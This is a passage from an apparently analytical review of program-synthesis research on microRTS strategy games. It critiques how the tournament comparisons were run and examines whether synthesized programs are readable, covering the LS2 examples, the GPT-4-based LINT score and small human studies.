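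The 2021 tournament's 18×8 map provides more evidence on unit control because each side has only a base and seven combat units, with no workers or resources. Two tree-search players that plan individual moves, A3N and NaïveMCTS, won 75% and 70% of the points against LS2 on this map. The limits of the language don't fully explain LS2's losses, because P2 used the same language to write a script that scored evenly against A3N, though it scored only 35% against NaïveMCTS.

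Good unit control cannot make up for a bad strategy. In one experiment, Leenders and colleagues used the same network to control the units and changed only the type of unit it built. It won all eight games against COAC when it built light units and lost all eight when it built heavy ones. A program that chooses the right type of unit can beat a player that controls its units much more precisely.

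### How far to trust the comparisons

Lelis's group ran all of its tournaments itself and chose the maps, the opponents and the way of selecting its own entries. The selection rules differed a good deal:

| System | Program entered for each map |
|---|---|
| LS2 | Best of ten runs |
| Bi-S+ | Best of the last 20 strategies, chosen separately for each starting position |
| 2L | Best of eight runs |
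| LISS | Best of six runs |
| InnateCoder | Nine programs drawn at random from 30 runs |

Choosing the best run can make a large difference. If one run in four produces a strong program, the chance that at least one of eight runs does is 1 − 0.75⁸, or about 90%. Choosing this way is legitimate, since anyone entering a competition would do the same, but the compute used then includes all eight runs. InnateCoder's random draw shows what to expect from a typical run. Its average of 63%, compared with 73% for LISS, is therefore no evidence that LISS is the better system, especially as the two tests shared only two maps.

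Moraes and colleagues note that RAISocketAI trained with a larger computing budget than InnateCoder, which makes InnateCoder's wins more impressive. During a match, however, the programs may have the advantage, because a short program runs almost instantly, while a large network may take longer than the competition's limit of 100 milliseconds to choose its actions. Moraes and Lelis tested LISS on ordinary laptop processors and do not report whether RAISocketAI kept to the limit, so slow hardware could have caused some of RAISocketAI's heavy losses on large maps.

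The synthesizers generated a new program for every test map, so none of these tournaments measured how well a program plays on a map it was not synthesized for.

An entry in the official competition would settle some of these doubts, because the organizers would set the conditions. The papers on LS2, sketch learning, Bi-S, 2L, LISS and InnateCoder report only tournaments that the group simulated itself. InnateCoder, which appeared in 2025, was also not tested against TMA, the winner of the 2024 competition. Leenders and colleagues rank TMA second on their 16×16 map, with Mayari fifth and COAC sixth. They describe InnateCoder as competitive with past winners, but they cite the group's own results for this, and none of their 13 players is a synthesized program.

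## Whether people can read the programs

Lelis's group cites readability as a main reason for writing strategies as programs. "Readable" can mean that a person can follow the text, predict how the program will play, or change it and get the intended effect. Following the text does not guarantee the other two. For example, every line of the small program in the first section is easy to follow, but a reader has to trace a match to see that its workers will attack in waves. In *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies*, Krishnan, Potts and colleagues (2026) use a definition from earlier research, which says that an explanation should ultimately let people predict what a model will do.

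### LS2's programs

Mariño and colleagues printed two of LS2's programs next to scripts by the programmers in their study, and explained how they work. The program for the 8×8 map, put into plain words, is:

```
1  for each unit
2      if an enemy is within 5 cells then
3          attack the closest enemy
4      else
5          harvest
6      train a worker
7      harvest
```

The strategy is easy to describe. Workers gather resources and attack enemies that come near, while the base keeps training more workers. When Mariño and colleagues removed line 7, the program's winning rate against P3, one of the four programmers, fell from 50% to 0%. Yet the line looks useless, because every worker has already received an order in line 3 or line 5, and a unit keeps its first action.

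They traced the effect to the game's built-in pathfinding code, which works out a route for each unit. If something briefly blocks the way, this code may find no route, and a worker ordered to attack stands idle. Line 7 then sends the worker towards the resources instead, which may clear the path for the next round of actions. None of this appears in the program, so a reader who understood every line and knew the priority rule would predict that line 7 does nothing, and might delete it. The program is short and clear, but predicting what it does or editing it also requires knowledge of the pathfinding code.

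Mariño and colleagues draw a more favourable conclusion. They see line 7 as an optimization that human programmers would struggle to discover. The program's form also helped them explain it because, unlike with a neural network, they could spot a line with no apparent purpose, remove it and compare the results. Still, reading alone did not reveal what the line was for, and the experiment was small. The game has no randomness, so two programs normally play only two different matches on a map, one from each side. The drop from 50% to 0% therefore probably means that one win or two draws became losses.

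On the 24×24 map, LS2's program resembles P4's script. Both train many workers and send most of them to attack, but P4 keeps five workers gathering resources and LS2 keeps two. Mariño and colleagues call this a key difference and suggest that people might find the right number hard to work out. LS2 had a higher winning rate than P4 against the whole field, but P4 had a winning rate of 62% in their direct matches. P4's bases can also always train workers, while LS2's train them only when two workers are gathering. Mariño and colleagues do not report replaying the matches with only the number of gatherers changed, which would be needed to learn whether two are better than five.

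Reading the programs also revealed faults. LS2's program for the 9×8 map trains ranged units and attacks, much like P2's very successful script. But its workers keep building barracks, which uses up almost all the player's resources, and it trains so many workers that they get in one another's way around the base. A game designer would want to find this kind of fault by reading. Mariño and colleagues do not report fixing the program and testing it again, so it is unclear how easily a person could have repaired it.

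### Later and longer programs

In 2022, Medeiros and colleagues printed a program that sketch learning had produced for a 24×24 map, and which won every match against COAC. It has three loops, one after the other:

- **The first loop** moves combat units towards the friendly unit with the least health and trains ranged units.
- **The second loop** makes units attack enemies within range and has a worker build a barracks.
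- **The third loop** sends four workers to harvest and everyone else to attack the enemy with the least health.

Medeiros and colleagues explain almost every line of the program. They also point out an effect that isn't written in it. The player builds only one barracks, because the ranged units then use up all the resources.

They "lightly edited" the program for readability before printing it. The printed commands for training and building omit the direction that other published programs include, so the editing probably removed some details.

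Even with this version, it is hard to predict what the units will do. The combat units get the order to join a friendly unit before any order to attack, so under the priority rule they should never attack. Medeiros and colleagues report that the ranged units do attack. The first order must therefore sometimes produce no action, perhaps because a unit has already reached the friendly unit, but the explanation does not cover this. A 14-line InnateCoder program for a 16×8 map has the same problem, because its order to move towards the healthiest friendly unit comes before its order to attack the closest enemy.

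InnateCoder's program for the 64×64 map is harder to follow. It has more than 20 lines, with nested loops and conditionals that check whether units are within striking range. Moraes and colleagues report that it defeats COAC, Mayari and RAISocketAI. They explain that it trains workers and ranged units only when the player is not in combat, so it concentrates on the economy and ranged units early on and later saves resources for the faster light units.

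Much of the program remains unexplained. One part, for example, sends units towards the farthest enemy when an opponent can strike one of the player's units. A reader can't tell from the code alone whether this is a useful manoeuvre or a leftover from the search that rarely has any effect. The nested loops make the program's behaviour even harder to predict, because a reader has to work out which earlier commands will already have spent the player's resources.

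Two selected programs are too few to establish a trend, and the maps differ greatly in size. But there are reasons to expect longer programs to be harder to read. Krishnan and colleagues cite earlier research that linked interpretability to a model's size and to the number of separate ideas a person has to keep in mind. The searches choose programs mainly by how well they play, so there is little to keep the programs short.

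### A score based on language models

In 2023, Bashir and colleagues proposed a cheap way to measure interpretability without human readers. Their method, called LINT, uses GPT-4 in three roles:

1. An explainer receives a program and a description of the Microlanguage. It describes the strategy in ordinary language, without going line by line.
2. A verifier checks the explanation for programming terms. If it finds any, the explainer has to write a new one.
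3. A reconstructor receives the explanation and the description of the language, but not the program. It makes five attempts to write a program that fits the explanation, and the best one counts.

The score is the average similarity between the original programs and the rebuilt ones:

$$\text{LINT} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} B(p_i,\,p_i')$$

Here *n* is the number of programs, *pᵢ* is an original program, *pᵢ′* is the best rebuilt version, and *B* measures how similarly the two behave.

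For microRTS, Bashir and colleagues used three versions of *B*. The first is the share of game positions in which both programs choose the same actions. The second is the share of ten opponents against which both programs get the same result. The third measures how much the programs differ in the units they train, the buildings they build and the resources they collect, where zero means no difference.

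They tested 20 programs from a single run of 2L on a 16×16 map. To see whether the score falls as programs become harder to read, they also added useless code, such as an order to harvest that only units unable to harvest could reach. The table compares the rebuilt programs with the originals, and adds a baseline in which another of the 20 programs, picked at random, takes the place of the rebuilt one:

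| Program compared with the original | Same actions | Same match results | Difference in units and resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt, no added code | 94% | 84% | 0.13 |
| Rebuilt, 10 useless lines added | 87% | 71% | 0.27 |
| Rebuilt, 23 useless lines added | 73% | 49% | 0.42 |
| Another program picked at random | 73% | 62% | 0.42 |

The score fell as expected, and with 23 useless lines the rebuilt programs were no more like the originals than a random choice from the same set. The explanations clearly helped, since without an explanation GPT-4 reproduced only 42% of the match results when given five attempts to write a good program. But match results are a loose test of similarity, since choosing the program with the most similar mix of trained units from the other 19 reproduced 77% of them, compared with 84% for the rebuilt programs.

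Bashir and colleagues also tested ten Java programs written by people. The rebuilt versions chose the same actions as the originals 98% of the time, and adding 71 useless lines lowered this to 85%. This does not show that people write more readable strategies than a search does, because GPT-4 already knew Java but had to learn the Microlanguage from the prompt. Bashir and colleagues also found that it took more useless code to confuse GPT-4 when the programs were in Java.

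LINT mainly tests whether a program's content is preserved when it is translated into prose and back. A model can pass by describing each order and its priority, without working out how a match will go. The prompts encourage this by telling the explainer to include the numbers and make the actions' order of priority clear.

The published examples also contain mistakes. One explanation describes harvest(2), an order for two workers to harvest, as a limit of two resources per unit, and the best rebuilt program sends up to ten workers. The prompt wrongly describes the attack command as an order to harvest, but the published explanations still describe it as an attack, presumably because of its name. Descriptive names evidently make the text easier to follow, but they don't show what happens when a path is blocked.

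The larger gap is that Bashir and colleagues checked the score against the amount of useless code, not against human readers. They say user studies should remain the gold standard, and warn that a language model may know more about strategy games than the people meant to learn from the programs. The score also depends on which model is used. A model stronger than GPT-4 might rebuild the padded programs perfectly, even though they would be no easier for a person to read.

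### Studies with people

No published study up to late 2026 appears to have asked people other than the authors to read, predict or edit synthesized microRTS programs. The 2021 study did not test whether its four programmers understood LS2's programs.

The closest evidence comes from Karel, a simple language for controlling a robot that moves around a grid and picks up or places markers. In *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies*, Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues (2021) asked people with a basic understanding of programming to improve synthesized programs on three tasks, one of which was to place a marker in each corner of the grid. The participants raised the average reward by 97.1% with three edits and by 125% with five.

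This is direct evidence that people can change synthesized programs with the intended effect. But the study was very small, with three participants listed in the acknowledgements. The programs also had a lot of room for improvement, since the maximum reward on these tasks is 1 and a program can only double its reward if it starts at 0.5 or below. Karel is also a simpler setting, because a program controls one robot that takes one action at a time, while a microRTS program directs many units that compete for resources and block one another's paths, against an opponent who is also moving.

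In a small robotics study in *Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations* (2022), people used logic programs extracted from robots' neural networks to predict the robots' decisions, choosing between two possible answers. They did better than random guessing, and were more accurate when they found the programs helpful. The paper describes this as a minimal experiment and calls for more rigorous studies.

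In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), 19 AI experts judged which of four types of program for the video game Pong was the most interpretable. They were told that they did not have to read the programs carefully, so their answers reflect first impressions. For *Can You Improve My Code?* (2023), students wrote game-playing programs, which the researchers then tried to improve with a local search. This shows that people can write in such languages, but not that they can understand programs produced by a search.

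Two papers from 2026 show that the gap remains. Krishnan and colleagues, who synthesize strategies for chess and Karel, cite LS2, sketch learning, and Mariño and Toledo's *Evolving Interpretable Strategies for Zero-Sum Games* (2022) as earlier work on strategies as programs. They write that researchers have paid much less attention to how well players can understand such strategies. Their paper has no human study either, but they plan to investigate whether learned strategies are interpretable and help people play better.

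In *DiPRL*, Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026) also leave human evaluation to future work. One of their programs balances a pole on a moving cart with a single conditional. It multiplies the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rotation speed by fixed numbers, adds the results, and pushes the cart left if the total is above a threshold and right otherwise. The program achieves the maximum score. Anyone can follow its rule, but it is much harder to tell from the numbers whether the pole will stay up. Hu and colleagues warn that people may trust a program too much because its text is readable, even when nobody has checked how it behaves.
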